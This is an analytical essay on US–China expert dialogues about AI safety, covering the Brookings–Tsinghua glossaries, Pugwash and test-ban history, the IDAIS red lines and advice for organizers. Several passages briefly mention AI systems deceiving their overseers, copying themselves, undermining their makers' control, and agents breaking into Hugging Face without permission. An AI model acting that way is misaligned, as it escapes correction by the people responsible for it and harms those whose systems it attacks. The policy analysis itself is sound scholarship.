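Remarks that were awkward for the Chinese government are some evidence that Fu Ying was giving her own judgment. Her comment that Chinese AI was "full of problems" is weak evidence, because she didn't say what the problems were. Her fair summary of Bengio's objection is somewhat better evidence, because she could easily have left it out, as Xinhua did.

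A change in Chinese policy would give the best evidence of whether Fu's argument is her own. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both open source and "controllability" in the same speech in July 2026, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reports that an October proposal for new Chinese export controls raised fears that foreigners would lose access to the country's open models. If Beijing did restrict them and Fu still argued that openness makes AI safer, the skeptic would have to accept the argument as hers. If she changed her mind on the same day as the government, without citing new evidence, the skeptic would have a good case.

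### The second edition of the safety report

When Bengio's team published the second edition of its report in February 2026, China had nominated a member of the expert advisory panel. The United States had not, although the first edition had named its Commerce Department. Bengio said that the American government had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. It gave no public reason, so the refusal could reflect an objection to the contents or the Trump administration's wider withdrawal from international agreements. China's support committed it to little, since the panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policies.

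Experts from both countries worked on the text regardless. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua were senior advisers, as was Nelson, who had shared the stage with Fu and Bengio. The writers included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Casper later gave feedback on the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai.

Chinese companies were less involved. The list of industry reviewers includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. Yet Bengio and colleagues discuss DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models by name in their section on open weights. Bengio's team may have asked the Chinese companies and received no answer. If these companies reviewed the next edition, they could correct any mistakes about their models before publication and supply evidence about faults that outsiders had helped them find.

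## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue since 2019

More than five years before the Paris debate, Fu Ying helped start a longer and more private exchange between Chinese and American experts. After a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019, people from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, discussed with her whether the two countries could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings and Fu's center, CISS, held the first round that October. Both teams later described the exchange publicly in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

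Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, recalled that people in both capitals were then talking about an AI arms race, while the two countries had little contact on the subject. He feared each would see the other building up, misread its intentions and build faster. He also thought that rules on nuclear weapons had started with the two strongest powers and spread from there, and he hoped rules on AI might do the same.

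By 2025 Colin Kahl, who had run Pentagon policy under Biden, was leading the American team. The Chinese team includes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who has taken part from the beginning, as well as political scientists, a military lawyer and retired officers. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two funders, the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest. A suspicious reader in Beijing could therefore point out that Western money supports the project.

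The teams meet in third countries, though they met by video during the pandemic. Brookings calls these countries neutral, but several rounds took place in Munich, and Germany is an American ally, so "neutral" means only that neither team is in its own country. The dialogue began in Trump's first term and continued through Biden's. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Xiao, Sun and colleagues count 14 rounds by June 2026. The experts therefore kept meeting during the two years when their governments held no official talks on AI.

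### How the meetings work

Many of the same people return from round to round. Xiao says the project can draw on nearly 30 experts in China and more than 20 in the United States, and that the Chinese group also meets on its own. For the first few years the teams published nothing about their talks, which Meserole thinks reduced the pressure on them. He also thinks the dinners and side conversations helped, because the participants already knew each other when the pandemic forced them onto video.

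The participants keep to fairly narrow questions, such as how an AI weapon identifies a target, what data its makers trained it on, and how it can comply with international law. Early on, each side also sent the other memos before a meeting. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI can fail. If American officers believe China doesn't understand these failures, they will expect it to deploy unsafe weapons early, and they may cut corners to keep up. Chinese officers can reason the same way about the United States. A competent memo from the other side gives officers less reason to think this, although it doesn't show that the other side's military will act on what the memo's writers know.

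Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution designed imaginary crises for the teams, including one in which an AI weapon causes an accident during a conventional war. She made sure nobody could tell which country was responsible. A player who doesn't know whose weapon it was has to consider how it might have malfunctioned before deciding whether anyone meant harm. When the experts met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences showed what each side considered most dangerous.

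The governments can ignore the dialogue, and the experts' agreements bind nobody. In the Brookings podcast from Geneva, R. David Edelman, a former US official on the American team, said that governments have "total deniability" about the outcomes. Experts can therefore try out ideas that diplomats could not mention without seeming to commit their ministries.

### Interest without trust

Edelman also said that the dialogue takes place in a context of mutual interest, not mutual trust. He meant that the two governments don't trust each other on AI, but that both would suffer if an AI error started a war or terrorists used a model to make a biological weapon. An American who thinks the Chinese military is dishonest can still believe it wants to avoid an accidental war, which is reason enough to discuss accidents with it. Xiao has similarly argued that practical cooperation should exist alongside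 competition.

Xiao and Meserole both say that the experts came to trust one another. That helps them speak frankly, but a Pentagon planner who has never met Xiao has no reason to share that trust.

Relying on self-interest encourages each side to be clear only where clarity helps it. Schneider observed that the United States had published policies on the military use of AI, while the Americans were still waiting for China to publish comparable ones. A government that thinks secrecy protects its weapons programs has a reason not to publish such policies, even if it sincerely fears an accident.

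### Two glossaries

The teams found that they needed to know what the other side meant by its terms, so they decided to write parallel glossaries. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) counts 64 terms from the Chinese side and 42 from the American side, and says the two sides had jointly interpreted 25 of them. Xiao was encouraged that the five official nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of work. She and her colleagues wanted to find the differences between the two sides, so they did not seek compromise wording that could have hidden them. They published the first versions of the glossaries in August 2024.

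Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) follows a paper that the Chinese government gave the United Nations in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features. It can kill, no human controls it at any point in the mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of target or circumstances, and it learns in ways that people can't predict.

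The Pentagon classifies a drone that picks its own targets as an autonomous weapon even if it has a recall button, but China wouldn't classify that drone as an unacceptable autonomous weapon. If a Chinese diplomat proposed a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, an American with the Pentagon's definition in mind would overestimate what China was offering. When he discovered the difference, he might think the diplomat had tried to trick him, although China's definition has been public since 2022. He could fairly complain that the ban would barely restrict China, because few armies want a weapon they can't stop. But the Pentagon doesn't ban the weapons covered by its broader definition either. It permits them if commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

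The Chinese experts wrote in their entry for "meaningful human control" that it is not an official military term. The Pentagon's policy also uses a different phrase, and the American experts took their definition from a paper by the scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Still, an American who got the Chinese experts' answer from a Chinese officer could easily mistake it for evasion.

The Chinese experts understand "meaningful human control" to mean that a person must confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes. In the American definition, operators must decide consciously, know enough to be sure that the attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon. Both governments could therefore promise meaningful human control and still build quite different weapons. An operator who presses "confirm" at every stage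 without understanding what is on the screen would meet the Chinese definition but not the American one. A single well-informed decision to launch a weapon that chooses its target an hour later might meet the American definition, but it would not meet the Chinese one because nobody confirms the target before the strike.

In a later addition to their glossary, the American experts defined "loss of control" as a situation in which people can't direct or oversee an AI system, perhaps because it deceives them or copies itself. In December 2025, the military law scholar Li Qiang wrote in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. If an American official had asked a Chinese counterpart in 2024 what Beijing was doing about loss of control, the Chinese official might have answered vaguely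 to avoid the subject, or because he was unsure what the question covered. These are hard to tell apart in a meeting. The American could have found out more by asking for a written definition, since someone who is merely unsure will usually try to supply one.

Li defined an AI system as out of control if it fails to operate as people intended or if they can't effectively supervise it and intervene. This is wider than the American definition because it also covers a translation program that makes a mistake. Following a Chinese safety framework, he also included the danger that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Americans usually call this misuse, since the AI is doing what its user wants. If the two governments agreed to warn each other about "loss of control" without noticing the difference, they would disagree about which incidents require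 a warning.

Defining terms can also confirm suspicions. The Chinese experts added to their definition of "transparency" that openness about AI systems must not harm national interests. A skeptical American would call this an escape clause, and he may be right. But he would know about the exception before negotiating and could ask what it covers. A Chinese expert could ask the same about American military secrets, which the American definition doesn't mention.

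### Results and claims of influence

The dialogue's written results are public. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans added nine terms to their glossary the next month and another in January 2026. Members of both teams have also written two collections of essays, Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, on criminals and terrorists, and *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by Sisson and others, on military AI.

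Their influence on governments is much harder to establish. Kahl said in January 2025 that the teams had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that he was proud Biden and Xi had endorsed this principle in November 2024. He didn't say the dialogue had caused the presidents' agreement. Forrest, who helped pay for the dialogue, went further at the same event and attributed the progress on nuclear weapons to the publication of a common glossary.

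Forrest is probably wrong about the glossary. It came out less than three months before the presidents' statement, and the American version mentions nuclear material only in its definition of ammunition.

There is better evidence that the experts reached the principle before the presidents endorsed it. Brookings reported in April 2024 that both teams thought humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Pentagon had already adopted this principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the US government did not need to learn it from the dialogue. The talks might still have made it easier for Beijing to endorse the principle publicly, but the Chinese team's publications offer little support for this. Tsinghua's report from the same month doesn't list nuclear weapons among the points of consensus. In 2026 Sun Chenghao described the presidents' agreement as a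 step that followed the official Geneva talks, and did not credit the unofficial ones. A Chinese scholar may have good reasons not to claim influence over Xi Jinping, so his silence doesn't prove that the dialogue had no influence. Testimony from a former official who had used the experts' work would be stronger evidence.

China-US Focus makes the broader claim that unofficial dialogues laid a foundation for the official one. The timing fits, since the experts began almost five years earlier. However, ChatGPT was released in between, and the two governments might then have wanted to discuss AI even if no expert had suggested it.

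After seven years in the dialogue, Ryan Hass of Brookings described its progress as "very jagged". He said meeting after meeting can seem to bring no progress before the talks suddenly become more productive. He may be right, but this belief makes failure easy to excuse, because participants can treat any number of fruitless meetings as the wait before a breakthrough. They could guard against this by announcing what they expect to finish in the next two years. Xiao said in 2025 that the dialogue had met its original objectives, but admitted that political tension had limited its progress and that new sanctions sometimes made the talks harder.

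### What skeptics say

One objection, which the membership lists support, is that the Chinese participants are closer to their government than the Americans are to theirs. The group that wrote the Chinese glossary included two professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, and two retired senior colonels. The wider Chinese team in 2024 also had "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Kahl had held a more powerful post than any of the people named, but he had left it.

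Lu Chuanying, one of the Chinese experts, told the Brookings audience that he was giving his personal view and didn't represent China. The Chinese speakers disagreed publicly about AGI. Lu doubted that current methods would lead to it, while his colleague Dong Ting said that many Chinese experts expected breakthroughs within about five years. But AGI is a fairly safe subject, and when a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed, only Schneider answered. Edelman, from the American team, accepts that experts are not the government and argues that this lets them explore ideas safely, though his argument is weaker for a professor employed by the military.

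Other critics think the meetings are mere talk. Edelman replies that officials rely on outsiders because they don't have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study of each question. Xiao similarly says that scholars should do the research before their governments are ready to talk. The Chinese team discussed the objection in Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026), a podcast with a segment called "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?" The glossaries are the best evidence that the meetings produce more than talk, because officials could use them immediately. Yet the texts the two governments published in September 2026 used different names for AI and left "incident" undefined. Officials may have read the glossaries, but they had not adopted the practice of comparing definitions in print.

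Participants can also mistake access for influence. A former official may describe a meeting to old colleagues, who listen but change nothing. Both teams are modest about their influence. Edelman says that unofficial talks can never provide more access than official ones and can at best contribute better ideas. Sun calls them a "supplementary channel" that can eventually support official talks, but he doesn't say when, which makes his claim hard to test.

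### The talks in Thailand and on the digital economy

While officials met in Geneva in May 2024, another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand. Two of the Americans described their work in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, said the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both published their definitions. The other American, a former senior official who asked not to be named, described an exercise in which a faulty algorithm causes an AI weapon to hit another country's plane and kill the pilot.

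The participants concluded that if a real incident occurred, nobody would believe it was an accident. They therefore began to work out what could make a claim of accident credible, and drafted standards for testing the weapons and ideas for investigating accidents. Xiao and colleagues raised the same danger in 2026, warning that governments may increasingly see system failures as signs of hostile intent.

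In one discussion about acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a 75 percent safety level. When the Americans objected to a 25 percent risk of an accident, he asked whether that meant one dead American. The former US official said the Chinese official may have been joking. The remark was ugly either way, but taking it as proof of what "the Chinese" think would be stereotyping. The Americans kept working with the group on testing standards.

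The same former official said that AI would probably not have been on the agenda for Biden and Xi's 2023 summit without unofficial talks. The group met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards, which shows it had access, but the only evidence that it influenced the summit is an anonymous participant's account.

The dialogue on the digital economy has a much wider agenda, which includes chips, rare earths and wireless networks as well as AI. Its participants, who include people from industry, address joint recommendations to both governments. At the eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, both sides acknowledged that tariffs and export controls had hurt the two economies. The Chinese side also conceded that China's retaliatory controls on rare earths could reduce its market share. The *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*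 (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025) recommends that neither country carry out cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers. It also proposes a dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on loss of control.

This format lets participants discuss the trade disputes that took over the official talks in Geneva. It also produces long lists of proposals that depend on trade policy, such as using Chinese batteries to power American data centers. The participants in Beijing called rebuilding trust the "primary prerequisite" for cooperation, whereas Edelman thinks a shared interest is enough to begin with.

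They also wanted the two governments to formally link unofficial talks to official ones in 2026. Officials would then find it easier to use the experts' work, but they would lose some of the deniability that Edelman values.

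## Scientists' closed meetings and the rules written for them

Cold War scientists relied on the same deniability. Twenty-two scientists and scholars from ten countries met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. At the Pugwash Conferences that grew out of this meeting, Americans and Soviets attended as individuals, talked in private and did not tell outsiders who had said what. The organizers also planned many social events to give people more chances to talk informally.

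The Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs. The organizers answered that scientists could put national loyalties aside for a few days. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), quote two historians of the conferences, Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse, who found that participants never managed this. The historians thought the belief still perhaps helped to preserve goodwill when relations between the governments were bad.

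The Soviet scientists' connections could also be useful to the Americans. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has argued that outside ideas seldom reached the Soviet leadership, but could change policy quickly when they did, because so few people made the decisions. In the mid-1960s, American participants argued that missile defenses would only lead each side to build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues disagreed at first, and Premier Alexei Kosygin still rejected the argument in 1967. Five years later, both governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited such defenses. Guest and colleagues cite the historian Paul Rubinson's view that Pugwash contributed to this treaty and to the partial test ban of 1963. But American officials had also made the case to Moscow, so it is hard to say how much the scientists added.

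### New data in the test-ban talks

Scientists from the two blocs also met officially in those years and fell out over a set of measurements. In the summer of 1958, experts appointed by their governments spent seven weeks in Geneva working out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that about 170 listening posts on land, a few on ships and some inspections could detect underground explosions as small as five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Their findings on underground explosions relied mainly on data from a single American test.

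That October, the United States set off more bombs under Nevada, and American seismologists found the explosions harder to tell from earthquakes than they had expected. In January 1959, the American delegation told the Soviets that the network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Restoring the original limit would have required the Soviet Union to accept more posts or more foreign inspectors.

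The Soviet delegation refused to discuss the new figures and accused the Americans of trying to undo an agreement that scientists from both sides had already reached. The suspicion had some basis, because influential Americans, including the physicist Edward Teller, opposed any test ban and welcomed data that made one look unworkable. But the seismic recordings from Nevada did not depend on Teller's politics, and Soviet seismologists were capable of checking them.

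Then the American physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge underground cavity. Hans Bethe, who favored a test ban, had to present this theory to the Soviets in late 1959. He later wrote that he was embarrassed because presenting it implied they would cheat on a massive scale. The experts ended that year's talks with separate statements, and President Eisenhower blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts.

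An American test in a salt cavity showed in 1966 that Latter's physics was sound. But later evidence helped the Soviet case on the question of how many Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. In 1962 the US government announced that it had overestimated the number.

Revisions like these are normal in science. But the 1958 experts had set a limit without agreeing what to do if later tests changed it, so each revision looked like a new bargaining position. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal. Governments that base an agreement on tests of AI models will face the same difficulty. They could reduce it by deciding at the start who may reopen discussion of the numbers and what data they must share.

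### Five joint statements on AI

In October 2023, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Pugwash conferences. Noema has a stake in the comparison because its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, helped run the third meeting.

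Most attendees are senior computer scientists, joined by governance scholars, former officials such as Fu Ying and a few people from AI companies. Over two or three days they discuss the risks in private, write down what they agree on and sign it. At several meetings they then presented the text to policymakers, including senior Chinese officials in Beijing in 2024. The public learns the conclusions and who supports them, but not who argued for what or which proposals the group dropped.

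CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research center, includes the first statement. Its 19 signatories, four of whom worked at Chinese institutions, ask governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of the companies that build them. They also ask leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

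The best-known statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came from the Beijing meeting of March 2024 and sets five limits. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, or unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other limits. Developers would have to show that their models stay within the limits, and countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

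The Beijing limits go well beyond a general appeal for safety, but they depend on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". In July 2026, agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, showing that AI could carry out a large attack without permission. The signatories had not set a figure for serious damage, so it is unclear whether the agents crossed the Beijing line.

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called for international emergency plans and for research on how one country could check another's safety claims. In Shanghai the following July, they addressed deception by AI systems, citing evidence that some already undermine their makers' attempts to control them. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during his visit, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

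The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports. The participants asked governments to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. They predicted that within a year, groups with very little technical skill would have some of the hacking abilities that only states have now, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Unlike most of the earlier claims, this prediction can be checked, in the spring of 2027.

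Rival governments can more easily agree to stop criminals and terrorists than to limit their own laboratories, so the London statement was politically easier to support than the one from Beijing. Less than a month later, Treasury Secretary Bessent used similar terms when he described a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors. He may have heard the scientists' argument, or he and the scientists may both have been reacting to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April.

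### Agreement in Singapore

Singapore's government hosted a larger meeting in April 2025. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives its goal as finding research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable". The participants settled on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring them after release. Max Tegmark of MIT, one of the organizers, said in The Star's *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust*, "The Americans and the Chinese agree." They did agree on the list, though the organizers had set out to make one that everyone could support.

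At a second meeting in May 2026, the group added a fourth area, preparing society for failures that nobody prevents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. People from these companies worked on the same document, each speaking as an individual, although NeurIPS had briefly barred Huawei's researchers two months earlier. Four months after the meeting, American agencies accused Alibaba of distilling American models.

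Casper and Mindermann argue that sharing much of this research serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". If so, that helps explain why the contributors agreed, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence of how they would handle a limit that carried a competitive disadvantage. The document also acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Its contributors want companies to have stronger incentives to use those methods. Creating such incentives is more a matter for governments and company boards than for a conference of scientists.

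### What the IAPS rules are for

Guest and two colleagues published their advice to organizers on the day the first IDAIS statement came out. One of the three, Fynn Heide, signed that statement and now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organizes IDAIS, so the later IDAIS meetings are not an independent test of the advice. The three studied Pugwash, a 1975 conference on genetic engineering at Asilomar in California, and a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI. They also drew on handbooks on unofficial diplomacy, most of which deal with violent conflicts, and on their own experience, which they described as limited.

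The rules for these meetings recommend non-partisan funding so that neither country can dismiss a meeting as the other's project. The evidence comes from Pugwash, which lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman with a reputation for sympathy toward communism. Non-partisan funding may not be enough, though, since some groups avoided Pugwash because they thought it too communist and others because they thought it too anti-communist. The Safe AI Forum takes no money from AI companies, but a critic in Washington could still object to its meetings with Chinese officials.

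They also want participants to seek the truth together instead of negotiating, because otherwise people may spend the meeting repeating their governments' positions. Besides Pugwash, they cite problem-solving workshops like those Herbert Kelman ran for Israelis and Palestinians. Paul Berg, the main organizer of Asilomar, thought technical problems, such as how to design organisms that could not survive outside a laboratory, had kept the scientists there engaged.

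The test-ban talks suggest that this rule will fail when people have a political stake in the answer to a technical question. The seismologists of 1959 had a technical question and good data, but every change in the answer affected how many foreign inspectors would enter the Soviet Union. A facilitator who told them to act like scientists would not have changed that. The rule probably works best before anyone has such a stake, which is a good reason to discuss a new risk early.

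#### Confidentiality

The Chatham House Rule lets people use what they hear at a meeting as long as they don't reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues recommend it because participants who fear trouble at home will otherwise say only what is safe. It can also protect a good proposal from reactive devaluation, since outsiders don't know which side suggested it. The Pugwash organizers considered confidentiality essential, but they had no open version of the same meeting to compare it with.

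Asilomar is a counterexample because Berg invited journalists. He thought their presence protected the results from the accusation that scientists had made a secret deal and imposed it on everyone else. The US National Institutes of Health then adopted the meeting's recommendations.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Suppose a participant says that a training method reliably prevents deception, and the group bases a recommendation on it. A specialist who was not invited may know of an experiment in which the method failed, but she can't correct the claim if she never hears it. Critics could at least check what Fu Ying and Bengio said in public in Paris. Organizers could still protect participants and get more outside criticism by publishing the technical claims and evidence without names. Guest and colleagues suggest a public summary, but mainly to show that experts in both countries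 are worried and to point to useful next steps.

#### Third countries, small groups and facilitators

Participants from other countries are supposed to keep a meeting from becoming a contest between the United States and China and make it look less like private foreign policy. Guest and colleagues support this mostly with reasoning. They point out, however, that of the ten countries that published the most AI research, all but the United States, China and India were clear American allies. Canadians and Britons bring expertise, but a Chinese scientist may feel that they add to the American side. The first IDAIS statement, which had four signatories from Chinese institutions, shows how easily this can happen.

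When a whole group is stuck, the organizers can hand the question to a few people with relevant knowledge. The Canadian scholar Peter Jones, who has run many unofficial dialogues, suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might find common ground where a mixed group can't, because they have lived similar lives. But small technical groups can also get stuck. The experts who failed to agree about seismic data in late 1959 were a working group that the main conference had set up to resolve the question.

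Facilitators can help when people talk past each other, for example because a term means something slightly different in Chinese. The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries serve the same purpose in writing. Jones describes a deeper misunderstanding, in which two groups each thought their own side's politics was messy and the other's was orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. The deadlock ended after Jones pointed this out.

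Jones is reporting his own success, but Americans and Chinese often make the same mistake of treating the other country as one person, as China's commerce ministry did in the distillation dispute. A facilitator could ask each delegation to describe a recent disagreement within its own government or industry, which would make that mistake harder to make.

### Who gets invited and what they discuss

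Guest and colleagues tell organizers to choose constructive people who want to solve the problem and will follow the rules. This prevents one hostile participant from ruining a meeting, but it can also make agreement look more common than it is. Suppose that 30 percent of AI experts in each country consider loss of control an urgent danger, and that organizers are nine times as likely to invite one of them as anyone else. The share of worried people at the meeting would be:

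(0.3 × 9) / (0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1) = 2.7 / 3.4 ≈ 0.79

These invented figures show how nearly four-fifths of the people at the meeting could support a view held by fewer than a third of experts in both countries. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord attended the Beijing meeting and found "remarkable agreement" about safety and red lines, Silicon UK reported. His remark describes the people in the room, who had come because they cared about AI safety.

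The agreement is still evidence against some stereotypes. An American who believes that no serious Chinese scientist worries about AI has to explain why Yao signed, whether or not he is typical. But how typical he is matters a great deal for predicting what Chinese laboratories will do. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people with both hawkish and dovish views of the other country, which helps. Organizers could also invite a few respected skeptics about extreme risks and publish their objections beside the joint statement.

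The advice to avoid much discussion of military AI is harder to defend. Guest and colleagues worry that military topics will make participants think about winning instead of about accidents that could hurt everyone. But the Brookings–Tsinghua teams have discussed military AI since 2019, and the talks have continued. A meeting that leaves out weapons, chips and surveillance may reach agreement because it avoids most of what the two governments disagree about.

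The 1963 test-ban treaty was a bargain of this kind. It stopped most of the radioactive fallout from the signatories' own testing, but because it left out underground tests, they could go on developing new weapons for decades. A meeting on AI accidents could do similar good while the military competition continues, as long as nobody presents its statement as settling the larger dispute.

### Careers, backlash and leaks

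Scientists who attend closed meetings take a personal risk. Guest and colleagues warn that critics may see the meetings as improper contact with an adversary and that officials may see them as unauthorized diplomacy. Several people connected with Pugwash lost influence this way, and the Johnson administration kept its distance because it feared being accused of dealing with communist stooges. If the same happened to AI researchers, a meeting could weaken the people in each country who argue for safety. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest that organizers consider keeping some names from the public, though they assume that governments will know who attended.

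They also warn that talk of extremely powerful AI can backfire. In their experience, some people who hear about catastrophic risks become more eager to build the technology first. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the history of race rhetoric in Washington.

Leaks of technical knowledge worry governments more. Guest and Williams (2024) explain in *Topics for track IIs* that safety and capability work overlap. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to control and also more useful, including to an army. Participants might also reveal how advanced their country's systems are. A rival that learned the AI running a power grid was easy to fool would know where to attack.

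Greater openness might also make a race more or less intense. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models of competition between developers. In one, everyone is less safe when competitors know more about each other's progress. In the other, this is true only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Because both models rest on strong assumptions, Guest and Williams consider ordinary national security a better reason for caution.

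Their solution is to choose subjects that reveal little, such as lessons from outside audits, possible red lines, or ways to notice when an AI system behaves abnormally. Guest and colleagues similarly suggest keeping to conceptual questions, but this conflicts with their advice that detailed technical discussion is the best way to get rivals thinking together. They probably overstate neither risk. As they point out, a researcher who wants to share a discovery can already publish it, so a meeting adds little danger. It would be sensible to limit technical discussion to published results, which participants could discuss in full detail without revealing anything new.

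### Whether the meetings change anything

Supporters can point to some signs of influence on policy. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped prepare the official talks in Geneva, but doesn't give a source for this. The World Economic Forum (2025) proposed red lines for AI and noted that the Beijing statement had explored a similar idea. This shows that the idea spread, but not that any government or company changed its behavior.

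Two of the people who signed in Beijing make better test cases, though neither shows what the meeting changed. Xue Lan's warning in September 2026 about self-improving models is close to the first red line, but he may have held this view before the meeting and helped put it into the statement. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the red line against helping people design weapons of mass destruction, yet in CAISI's tests two years later his company's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more freely than American models did. Giving such answers is not the same as substantially helping someone build a weapon, and Z.ai has since helped write safety guidelines for open models.

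Guest and colleagues cite no study that compares participants' beliefs before and after a meeting on AI safety, but researchers have measured the effects of other kinds of dialogue. In *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts* (2005), Deepak Malhotra and Sumanasiri Liyanage studied young Sri Lankans who had attended a four-day peace workshop with members of other ethnic groups. A year later, the participants showed more empathy toward those groups than similar people who had not taken part. Some of the comparison group had also been candidates for the workshop, which makes it less likely that the participants were more empathetic to begin with.

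Senior scientists may be harder to influence than young people, and more empathy would not necessarily improve their judgment about AI. But the organizers of IDAIS could use the same method. If they had 60 suitable candidates for 30 places, they could choose by lot and ask all 60 the same questions beforehand and six months later. Some questions should have known answers, such as which tests the other country's laboratories have published, to show whether participants had become better informed or only friendlier.
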